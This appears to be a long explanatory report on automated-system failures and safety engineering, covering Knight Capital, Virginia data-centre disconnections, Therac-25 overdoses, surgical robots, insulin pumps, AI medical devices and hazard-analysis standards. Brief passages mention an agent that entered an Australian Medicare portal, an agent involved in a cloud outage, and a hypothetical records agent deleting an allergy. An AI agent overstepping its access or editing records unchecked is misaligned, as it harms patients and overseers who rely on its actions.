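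Researchers who study high-reliability organisations stress attention to small warnings, and Knight had received some. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Nobody acted on them, partly because Knight had not designed them as alarms. The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. Knight ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it owned and shares it owed. At the average rate at which these positions grew, an enforced limit would have stopped the trading in less than a second.

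Knight bore the loss, which largely spared other investors, but a rival soon took the firm over. The SEC fined Knight $12 million and made it hire an independent consultant to review its controls. This was the first case under a rule, adopted after the Flash Crash, that requires brokers to have automatic limits on the orders they send. In 2014 the SEC also required exchanges and some other trading systems to test their software and plan for failures, but this requirement did not cover most brokers.

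### The Virginia data centres

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres, the buildings that house computers for internet services and AI. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, data centres there stopped drawing about 1,500 MW from the grid almost at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the power grid, and its *Incident Review* explains how two sensible automatic rules combined to cause the drop.

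A device that protects a power line from lightning had failed and caused a short circuit. The utility's equipment disconnected the line, then tried to reconnect it three times from each end. This is standard practice because many short circuits, such as those caused by a falling branch, clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so the attempts led to six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each one reduced the local voltage to 25–40% of normal for about a twentieth of a second.

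Data centres have batteries to cover such dips and usually return to the grid within moments. But many also count the dips, and after three within a minute, a typical system switches the building to its own generators until someone reconnects it by hand. NERC (2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out". The rule is reasonable because repeated dips may mean that a longer failure is coming, and the batteries last only long enough to start the generators. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and by then the voltage had been low for a total of a sixth of a second. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected with the third dip and stayed off for hours.

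A sudden loss of demand is dangerous because power stations are still producing electricity that nobody is using, which raises the grid's frequency and voltage. In Virginia, the frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and the voltage to 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that supports the voltage. NERC found that neither value reached a level that threatened the grid, although the headline of Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* suggests that a blackout was close. A much larger loss of demand might threaten the grid, because power stations disconnect to protect themselves if the voltage rises too far. In Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, generators disconnected one after another as the voltage rose. The disconnections raised the voltage further, and almost the whole mainland lost power.

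The Virginia failure has happened again. A second event, on 17 February 2025, involved about 1,500 MW according to PJM, the regional grid operator. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* quotes NERC's chief engineer, who put it at 1,800 MW. On 22 July 2026 about 3,800 MW disconnected, the largest such event PJM has seen. Preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility, describe two losses of about 2,970 MW and 1,100 MW, just over a minute apart. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that the first loss raised the voltage and that this caused the second, which would make the event both a common-cause failure and a cascade. But the second loss also came seconds after another failed attempt to reconnect the line, so a further voltage dip may have contributed. PJM rebalanced the grid within nine minutes, and the data centres returned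 within half an hour.

Change has been slow. In January 2025 NERC recommended that grid companies study how much load a fault could disconnect and take this into account when setting their lines to reconnect automatically. It later found that most lacked adequate procedures for data centres. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert issued in May, listed seven "essential actions", including fault recorders at data centres and direct communication with their staff. Companies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for failing to take the actions.

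In July 2026 the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to submit compulsory standards (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC submitted them in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). These standards may not solve the main problem yet, because Wharton expected the first set to cover connection requirements and data for computer models, with minimum rules on staying connected during a voltage dip to follow in 2027. A separate proposal by PJM (2026) would require data centres in its region to stay connected.

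*Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the standards would apply to sites of at least 50 MW. In May, NERC was considering a 20 MW threshold. Data Center Dynamics reports that 60 data centres disconnected in July 2024. They averaged about 25 MW each, so a 50 MW threshold could exempt some of them. The comparison is rough because several buildings can count as one site.

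Leveson's account fits these events better than Perrow's. The first event may have been hard to foresee, but by July 2026 engineers had known the mechanism for at least 18 months. There was no limit on how data centres may disconnect, and no one had the authority to enforce one.

### What language-model agents control so far

The programs in these three failures followed short, simple rules, and none used a language model. Language-model agents can take a much wider range of actions, so their role in infrastructure matters.

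Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, as distinct from the office computers that handle email and bills. In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partners from six other countries published official guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. According to the guidance, companies typically use predictive models close to the equipment, for example to estimate when a generator will need repair. They use language models mostly in the business network, where the models may analyse data exported from the plant.

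The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, states that AI agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. It gives no figures and does not specify whether the agents control equipment, such as valves, or only do office tasks, such as drafting maintenance schedules. On the available evidence, language-model agents rarely control physical infrastructure directly.

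As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of such an agent causing a major outage of power, water or transport. Amazon's Kiro agent was involved in a cloud outage, but that affected a tool for analysing costs. This is only slightly reassuring, because agents can hardly cause accidents with equipment they do not control, and a utility may not disclose an agent's involvement. An agent in an operator's business network could also interrupt a physical service indirectly. In 2021, criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, and the company shut down its pipeline for several days as a precaution.

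Official statistics might not show such a case clearly either. UNDRR's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025), the United Nations' list of hazards for disaster planning, has 281 entries, including critical infrastructure failure, power outages and seven cyber hazards, such as malware and denial of service, but none for autonomous systems. A government that used the list to record its losses would file a blackout caused by an agent under power outages, which is defensible because a blackout caused by a fallen tree belongs there too. But most of the cyber entries describe deliberate attacks, so an agent that disrupts a service by mistake does not clearly fit any of them.

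### Working back from the worst consequence

Nobody can list every fault that might start a cascade, so some operators first decide which outcomes they could not accept, then look for the actions that could lead to them. The Five Eyes guidance recommends one such method for AI agents, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed.

In the Virginia case, the unacceptable outcome is a regional blackout, and the dangerous state is a loss of more demand than the grid can absorb. Switching a data centre to its generators is an ordinary action, but it would contribute to that state if the voltage had already recovered or if dozens of nearby data centres switched at the same moment. Reconnecting them all at once would cause a sudden power shortage. The limits that follow from this analysis require data centres to stay connected through short voltage dips, avoid all switching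 at once, and reconnect gradually.

The analyst can use this method without predicting what will cause the dip, which was a failed lightning protector in 2024 and apparently a badly tightened bolt in 2026. But the analyst must know that data centres count dips, and the grid's operators did not know this in July 2024. The method therefore depends on companies sharing their equipment settings, and no comparable list of settings exists for a language model.

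Giving units different rules can also prevent them from all acting at once. Germany once required solar panels to disconnect if the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This was harmless when there were few panels, but as their number grew, the grid could have lost several large power stations' worth of electricity at once. The government had the owners of hundreds of thousands of installations change their settings so that panels would disconnect at different frequencies.

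### Separation, advice and rate limits

The simplest way to keep an agent from damaging a plant is to give it no route to the controls. CISA recommends that the plant's network send data out to the AI system without giving the system continuous access to the network. Some companies enforce this with hardware that can transmit in only one direction. An agent on the receiving end could read every pressure gauge in a waterworks but could not open a valve.

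An agent could still give bad advice. CISA's guidance says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for infrastructure equipment, because they can make up plausible but false information. It advises operators to limit AI's active control unless a person is involved in the decisions. A cautious operator would let an agent advise for some months and compare its suggestions with what the staff did. The Five Eyes guidance similarly recommends increasing an agent's autonomy in steps, starting with low-risk tasks, and being ready to reduce it again. It adds that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

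Advice can turn into control without anyone deciding that it should. If the staff of a waterworks have accepted 500 suggestions in a row, they may hardly read the next one. If a thousand waterworks take advice from the same model, its mistakes are a shared cause of failure, even though a person approves each action.

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to approve them. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), data centres' power use can drop within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore match human involvement to the task. They would allow fully automatic operation for balancing a grid within milliseconds, if engineers have shown that the safeguards work. A person would supervise steady operation, approve each important step in restoring a service after a failure, and take overall command in a crisis.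 Most language models are too slow for millisecond control, so conventional controllers are likely to remain in use for it.

Where waiting for a person to approve each action would take too long, rate limits can give staff time to notice a problem. An agent that is allowed to change the pressure in one district by at most 2% an hour needs five hours to change it by about 10%, and staff may notice complaints from that district before the agent reaches the next. Companies can limit software updates in the same way. If an operator with 1,000 waterworks updates ten first and waits a day, a fault that appears immediately stops only those ten. Rate limits also delay correct actions. A burst pipe may require a large change in pressure at once, so somebody has to be able to override the limit.

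### Circuit breakers and manual operation

A market circuit breaker stops all trading programs at once. This interrupts their reactions to one another and gives people time to check whether a price makes sense. The five-second pause during the 2010 Flash Crash suggests that even a short interruption can help, although prices might have recovered without it. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the American stock market fell far enough to trigger the 7% halt on four days, and reopened each time without a repeat of the Flash Crash.

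A badly designed circuit breaker can add to a panic. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. After a 5% fall, investors had reason to sell quickly before the market closed for the day. Trading ended early on two of the first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour, and the authorities then suspended the rule. Halts in individual shares can also interfere with each other. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to price funds that held the paused shares.

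A power grid cannot stop for five minutes while people decide what to do, because supply has to match demand at every moment. Its operators rely on spare capacity and on dividing the grid into parts that can run separately. They also need a way to work without the automatic system. CISA recommends that any process using AI be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and that operators set thresholds in advance for doing so. Manual control worked in Ukraine in December 2015, after hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored it within hours, partly by driving to substations and closing the switches by hand.

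The Ukrainian staff still knew how to run the equipment by hand. CISA warns that workers who rely on AI may lose such skills, and Bainbridge gave a similar warning about automation in 1983. Keeping the skills takes regular practice, which costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Operators also need enough skilled people. A water company with 40 pumping stations and six people who can run one by hand can cope with a faulty controller at one station, but not with a faulty update that stops all 40.

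## Automated machines in medical care

Stopping a faulty medical machine can harm a patient who depends on it, such as someone in surgery or on an insulin pump, whereas a waterworks can switch to manual control while staff look for the fault. Patients often cannot move away from the machine because they are under anaesthetic or alone in a shielded room. They are already ill, so if a patient gets worse, doctors may reasonably blame the disease rather than the machine.

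A dangerous medical device is hard to notice because some patients have complications even when the device works properly. Suppose 5% of patients have a serious complication after a certain operation, and a faulty device raises this to 6%. A hospital that performs the operation 200 times a year would see about 12 complications instead of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. The cause is clearer when a factory robot crushes a worker's hand.

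### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Eleven hospitals in the United States and Canada installed one. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed these accidents from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

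| Place and date | Estimated dose (rads) | Early explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | The disease, or a normal reaction to treatment | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| Hamilton, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | A faulty switch | Severe hip damage; died of cancer |
| Yakima, December 1985 | Unknown | "Cause unknown", after staff had ruled out a heating pad | Minor disability and scarring |
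| Tyler, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | An electric shock | Died after five months |
| Tyler, April 1986 | About 25,000 | A software error | Died after three weeks |
| Yakima, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | A software error | Died in April |

The machine treated shallow tumours with a weak electron beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deep tumours it used a beam with about 100 times the current. This beam struck a metal target to produce X-rays, and a filter then absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, the patient received a huge dose.

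In Tyler, Texas, this happened because an experienced technician typed quickly:

1. She entered "x" for X-rays out of habit and went on to the bottom of the screen. The software began setting up the strong beam, including magnets that took about eight seconds to adjust.
2. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons, and returned to the bottom before the eight seconds were over.
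3. One part of the program read the new letter and moved the turntable to the electron position.
4. Another part, which controlled the beam, checked for changes only at the start of the eight seconds. It missed the correction and kept the X-ray settings.
5. The screen displayed "beam ready", and she started the treatment.

The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and indicated that the patient had received far too little radiation. The technician pressed a key to proceed, as she usually did after the machine's frequent harmless pauses. The patient was getting up to fetch help when the beam struck him again. She could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

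AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault at first. After the second accident in Tyler, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the technician until they could trigger it at will. He then told AECL how fast the technician had to type to trigger it.

The 1987 accident in Yakima had a different cause. During setup, a counter rose by one each time the program ran a certain routine, and the program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th run. The technician pressed a button just as this happened, and the program skipped the check.

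Both were coding errors, and they were so harmful because AECL had left hardware interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The older Therac-20 contained the same error as the machine in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, students who edited their entries in unusual ways kept blowing its fuses, but nobody was hurt, because the interlocks' separate circuits prevented the beam from turning on. This comparison resembles the matched controls in the ROGUE-AI experiments, since the error was the same and only the protection differed.

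AECL's confidence in the machine delayed the discovery of its faults. After the Hamilton accident, AECL redesigned a switch that it only suspected of causing the overdose, then claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Staff in Yakima relied on that claim when they ruled out an overdose. Hager recalled that after the first accident in Tyler, AECL told him it knew of no other overdoses, although it had investigated the one in Hamilton eight months earlier. The Tyler hospital put the machine back into service, and four days later it injured a second patient there.

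The eventual remedies for the Therac-25 included hardware interlocks. However, Leveson observes in her 30-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Such a backup may share the fault it is supposed to catch.

### Surgical robots

In 1985 only manufacturers and importers had to report injuries involving medical devices to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990, and the FDA now publishes the reports in its MAUDE database. Much of what is known about the safety of surgical robots comes from this database. Most of these robots have little autonomy. A surgeon moves the controls at a console, and the robot's arms copy the movements inside the patient.

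*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) analyses adverse event reports from 2000 to 2013. *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) covers a more recent period for the best-known make of surgical robot.

| | Alemzadeh and colleagues | Hsieh and Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2000–2013 | January 2015–June 2025 |
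| Reports | 10,624 | 66,651 |
| Injuries | 1,391 | About 8,800 |
| Deaths | 144 | About 490 |
| Injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations | 83 (since 2007) | 58 |

MAUDE does not record how many operations went well, so both rates depend on separate estimates of the total. Alemzadeh and colleagues used the manufacturer's figures for the United States. The 15.9 million operations in the newer study look like a worldwide total. If hospitals abroad report a smaller share of their injuries to the American regulator, the rate would fall even if surgery were no safer. Surgeons also now use robots for a different mix of operations.

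The older study is still useful for its description of what went wrong. Pieces of broken or burnt instruments fell into patients in 1,557 cases. Another 1,078 reports described instruments that moved uncontrollably or switched themselves on or off, with 52 injuries and two deaths. Most of these events were probably malfunctions, often a broken cable or wire. When the system displayed an error, the team usually finished the operation without the robot. Human takeover works better in surgery than in a car because the surgeon is already paying attention, but surgeons trained mainly on robots may have little practice operating by hand.

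A report of a death does not establish that the robot caused it. Reported deaths were about nine times as frequent in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology, urology and general surgery, but many operations in the first group are more dangerous with or without a robot. Hsieh and Huang found about 30 times as many reported injuries per operation with the da Vinci SP, a newer model that works through a single incision, as with the standard models. The difference is too large to ignore, but surgeons may use the SP for different patients or report its problems more readily.

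### How a wrong glucose reading becomes a wrong dose

An automated insulin system makes many treatment decisions without input from a doctor or the patient. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. With too little insulin, they can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid, within hours. With too much, they can lose consciousness or die.

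The system consists of a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump and a program that adjusts the pump every few minutes. It is only partly autonomous, because the user usually has to enter meals. Control-IQ, a program for pumps from the American company Tandem Diabetes, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. It reduces insulin if the prediction is low and stops it below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Above 180 it can give an extra dose, at most once an hour. Leaving aside insulin that is still working from earlier doses, the extra dose is

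*D = 0.6 × (G − 110) / F*

where *G* is the predicted glucose and *F* is the amount by which one unit of insulin lowers this user's glucose.

Suppose *F* is 50 and the user's glucose is steady at 130, which calls for no extra dose. If the sensor reads 100 too high, at 230, the program gives 0.6 × 120 / 50 = 1.44 units. This lowers the true level by 72, to 58, which is low enough to cause shaking and confusion. If the sensor still reads 100 too high, it displays 158, so the program does not stop the insulin and the low-glucose alarm does not sound.

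The factor of 0.6 and the one-hour limit reduce the damage. A full dose would have been 2.4 units and, by the same arithmetic, would have lowered the user's glucose to 10, which could be fatal. But the alarm offers no independent protection, because it relies on the same sensor as the dose. A finger-prick blood test does, if the user has a reason to take one. Comparing each reading with the last would catch a sudden jump but might miss an error that lasts for hours. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* stresses that a sensor's readings form a time series and are not independent measurements.

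In September 2024 Abbott recalled some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors because they could read too high, with two reported injuries, according to Epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (2024). A later recall concerned sensors that read too low. By 7 January 2026 Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with that fault. The FDA mainly describes the danger as users making wrong decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin. An automated pump connected to such a sensor could also withhold insulin that the user needed, without the user deciding anything.

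A recall of Tandem's Mobi pump in November 2026 shows that it is not always safe for a machine to stop. When the pump detects a blockage in the flow of insulin, it sounds an alarm and suspends delivery until the user responds. Some pumps did this when there was no blockage, and Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). A false alarm can cause the same harm the safeguard was designed to prevent, because a user who sleeps through it gets no insulin.

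These systems also improve glucose control. In a six-month American trial published in 2019, adults and teenagers using Control-IQ spent 71% of the time in the target glucose range, up from 61%, while the comparison group stayed at 59%. The evidence on rare emergencies is less reassuring. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, a combined analysis of trials, found eight cases of ketoacidosis among 519 young people, seven of them in the groups with automated systems. Across the trials, the estimated risk was about twice as high with automated systems as in the comparison groups, but eight cases are too few for a precise estimate.

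Ordinary use produces more mundane problems. In *Hybrid closed-loop therapy in adults with type 1 diabetes in England*, 19 of 36 reported problems involved sensor failures, inaccurate readings or skin reactions. *Themes, Rates, and Risk of Adverse Events of the Artificial Pancreas* points out that nobody outside the companies can calculate a reliable rate of problems among American users from the FDA's reports, because manufacturers keep their sales figures confidential.

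### AI-guided surgery and the question of cause

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 its supplier, Acclarent, added machine learning. The FDA received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before the change and at least 100 in the four years after, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation. At least ten people were injured, and two of them had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both are suing and allege that the AI contributed.

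Reports per year rose about ninefold, which justifies an investigation but does not establish that AI was the cause. The number of operations may also have grown, the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one event, and publicity encourages reporting. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent and so has an interest in the matter, maintains that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence of a causal link.

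Acclarent described the AI as identifying parts of the patient's anatomy and calculating the shortest valid path between two points. Most of the reported injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were, and that kind of error could come from the tracking equipment or from a poor match between the scan and the patient's head. An investigator could replay the recorded data from each operation through the old and new software. If both put the instrument in the same wrong place, the AI would be an unlikely cause.

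Reports on other products are just as hard to interpret. Reuters found 1,401 reports about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, and at least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Sixteen were about Medtronic heart monitors that had allegedly missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed one.

Recalls are better evidence of a defect, because they usually follow an investigation. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for comparable devices. Insufficient testing is a plausible reason. Most AI devices reach the American market without trials on patients, because the manufacturer can instead show that they resemble an earlier product, which may have contained no AI.

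Surgical robots with more autonomy will need different evidence. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for surgical robots, covering delays, control of movement and software. The agency scheduled a separate workshop for 2 and 3 December on robots that act autonomously or under remote control (FDA, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities*, 2026).

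### Software that triages, prescribes or edits records

Software can also harm patients without touching them. A triage program ranks patients by urgency, and its failures are easy to overlook because a patient it misses looks like any other patient who got worse. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan studied a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They checked every patient's records, including those of patients who had triggered no alarm, and found that the program missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alarms for 18% of all patients in the hospital. The study did not measure whether any of the missed cases led to deaths.

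In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which a program from the company Doctronic renews certain prescriptions without a doctor's approval, after doctors have reviewed the first 250 in each class of drugs. If one renewal in 100 were wrong, there would still be about an 8% chance that those 250 contained no mistakes. Renewals are a sensible place to start because a doctor has already chosen the drug, but the program has to detect changes in the patient's health, such as pregnancy or new kidney disease.

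An agent that edits medical records can cause harm long after the edit. Suppose that, while tidying a patient's file, it removes "penicillin allergy" because a later note does not mention it. Months later a doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient stops breathing. The doctor and the pharmacy's allergy check both relied on the edited record, so neither could catch the error. An investigator would need a log of every change, showing the earlier text and the person or program that changed it.

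Many such cases would probably not appear in MAUDE, because much of the software that hospitals use for administration and note-taking is not a medical device under American law, so the usual duty to report does not apply. The agent that entered an Australian Medicare portal was discovered through its developer's own logs.

### Managing risk under ISO 14971

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to list a device's hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, and work out how each could injure someone. They must estimate each risk, compare it with limits they set in advance, and reduce it where necessary. They must then judge whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and keep collecting information from users after the device goes on sale.

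A common way to estimate the probability of harm is

*P = P₁ × P₂*

where *P₁* is the probability that a dangerous situation arises and *P₂* the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose an insulin user has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a sensor error large enough to cause an overdose, and one such error in 50 puts the user in hospital. The yearly risk is one in 50,000, or ten people a year among 500,000 users. A better sensor lowers *P₁*, while a cap on doses lowers *P₂*.

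ISO 14971 ranks a safer design above protective measures such as alarms, and protective measures above warnings. AECL's first remedy after the accidents in Tyler was close to the bottom of this order. The company wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. The standard also requires manufacturers to check whether a protective measure creates new risks, as the blockage alarm on the Mobi pump did.

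Software makes *P₁* very hard to estimate. AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number. The analysis also excluded programming errors. The first edition of IEC 62304, a later standard for medical software, required manufacturers to assume that the software would fail and to judge the danger by the consequences. Under that assumption, the Therac-25 would have needed a hardware interlock.

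### When the device changes after approval

Manufacturers of AI devices often want to retrain them on new data, but a significant change normally requires a new application to the FDA, which could take months for each update. Since the end of 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve a series of changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes, assesses their risks, and explains how it will collect data and how it will retrain and test each version. It may then release any update that follows the plan and passes the tests. Under such a plan, a manufacturer could retrain a program that detects irregular heartbeats, using data from a new brand of sensor, but could not turn it into a program that diagnoses heart attacks.

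Such a plan works best if the manufacturer freezes each version, tests it and then releases it. A device that learns continuously is harder to control, partly because it affects the data it learns from. Suppose a sepsis program correctly warns about 100 patients, and early treatment prevents sepsis in 60 of them. The records now contain 60 apparent false alarms. If the program retrains on these records, it learns not to warn about similar patients. It may still score well on new test data, because they contain the same mistake.

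Small changes can also add up. If each update is allowed to detect up to one percentage point fewer cases than the last, a program that detects 90% of cases could detect only 80% after ten updates, even though each update passed its test. Comparing every update with the original version prevents this. But if copies in 500 hospitals each learn from their own patients, they soon become 500 different programs, and each may be used on too few patients for anyone to notice that it has become worse.

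Freezing a program permanently would not solve the problem, because patients, laboratory tests and treatments change too. A hospital could make retraining safer by recording which patients received treatment because of a warning, so that the manufacturer does not count those warnings as false alarms. This would take doctors extra time, and they may not always know whether they would have treated the patient anyway.

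## Estimating the risk of behaviour that cannot be listed in advance

To assess almost any machine, engineers list its hazards, rate them, reduce the larger risks and judge what remains, much as ISO 14971 requires for medical devices. Suppose a hospital wants a wheeled robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards, and the robot weighs 150 kilograms when loaded. Its makers might start with the list below, rating each hazard's severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two ratings.

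| Hazard | Severity × likelihood | Measure | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot runs into someone's legs | 3 × 4 = 12 | Lower speed, and a scanner that stops the robot | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| A ward receives the wrong medicine | 5 × 2 = 10 | Nurse scans a label before the drawer opens | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Robot blocks a corridor in an emergency | 4 × 2 = 8 | Brake release, so that staff can push it aside | 2 × 2 = 4 |

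Multiplying severity by likelihood is crude, because a death every few decades (5 × 1) scores the same as a bruise every day (1 × 5). The makers also need a limit for the remaining risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive normally considers a yearly risk of death intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for a worker and above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the owner has to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

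The table has no row for a hazard that nobody has thought of. Leaving a hazard out has the same effect on the result as rating its likelihood as zero.

### Integrity levels

The first measure in the table works only if the scanner reliably stops the robot. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electronic and programmable safety equipment, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for such functions. For a function that works continuously or often, each level corresponds to a range of hourly rates of dangerous failures, which are failures that leave the function unable to protect anyone.

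| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures of one unit that never switches off |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Suppose the makers accept one serious injury in 20 million hours of operation and expect one in ten failures of the stop function to injure someone. The function can then fail at most once in 2 million hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is within the SIL 2 range. At that rate, a fleet of 500 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year would have about one such failure a year and one serious injury every ten years.

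Engineers can estimate these rates for relays and sensors from service records, because such parts wear out. Software instead fails in the same way whenever the same inputs occur, and nobody knows how often they will. The standard therefore prescribes stricter development methods for software at higher levels, without calculating a failure rate. From SIL 2 upwards, it recommends against using AI to correct faults.

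An integrity level also covers only failures to meet the function's specification. A scanner that detects obstacles at ankle height may satisfy SIL 2 and still let the robot drive into the overhanging end of a stretcher, because the beam passes underneath.

### Three ways of looking for hazards

A better search makes the list more complete. In failure mode analysis, the analyst asks how each of the robot's parts could fail and traces the effects, such as a worn brake pad letting the robot roll down a ramp. STPA, which the Five Eyes guidance recommends for AI agents, starts instead with the commands that control the robot. For each command, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to withhold it, give it in the wrong circumstances, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it for too long. For example, the command to unlock the drawer is harmless when a nurse is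 standing there, but dangerous if given a minute earlier, when only a confused patient is there.

Both methods start from the robot's intended job. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) argues that this leaves out encounters unrelated to the job, which may make up most of what an autonomous robot has to deal with. Its method gives analysts a new set of guidewords, or short prompts, for the things and people a robot might meet.

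| | Failure mode analysis | STPA | Environmental Hazard Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Parts | Commands | Surroundings |
| Finds, for the hospital robot | A worn brake lets it roll down a ramp | It unlocks the drawer before a nurse has arrived | An unsteady patient leans on it while it waits for a lift |
| Tends to miss | Harm in which nothing has broken | Circumstances that the analyst does not think of | Faults inside the robot |

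A patient leaning on a robot that is waiting for a lift will fall if the lift arrives and the robot drives off. Failure mode analysis is unlikely to find this accident, because every part has worked. An analyst using STPA could find it, because "drive off" is a command given in the wrong circumstances, but only after imagining someone leaning on the robot. Environmental Hazard Analysis prompts the analyst to ask who might touch a waiting robot and why. The evidence for this method is several small trials at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in 2011 and 2012, which do not establish that it prevents accidents.

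Using all three methods would lengthen the list, but nobody could tell how much was still missing. The same difficulty arises under ISO 21448 with hazardous scenarios that developers do not know about.

### Why test driving cannot settle the matter

Instead of adding up the risks on a list, a maker could measure how often the machine actually fails. A well-known argument holds that this is impossible for very rare failures, at least before the machine goes on sale. Applied to driverless cars, it runs as follows:

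1. A driverless car is acceptable only if it kills people no more often than human drivers do, which is very rarely per mile.
2. Nobody can list every situation in which it might kill someone, so the death rate has to come from observed driving.
3. A distance driven without a death shows only that the rate is probably below some limit, and that limit falls slowly as the distance grows.
4. To bring the limit down to the human rate, a maker would have to drive farther than any test fleet can before the car goes on sale.

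Test driving therefore cannot show in advance that the car is acceptable.

The limit comes from a short calculation. If each mile carries the same small probability *p* of a death, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

*n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

For a very small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

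*p ≈ 3 / n*

Using the rule of three, statisticians can state with 95% confidence after 3,000 trials without a failure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This means that if the rate were higher, 3,000 trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

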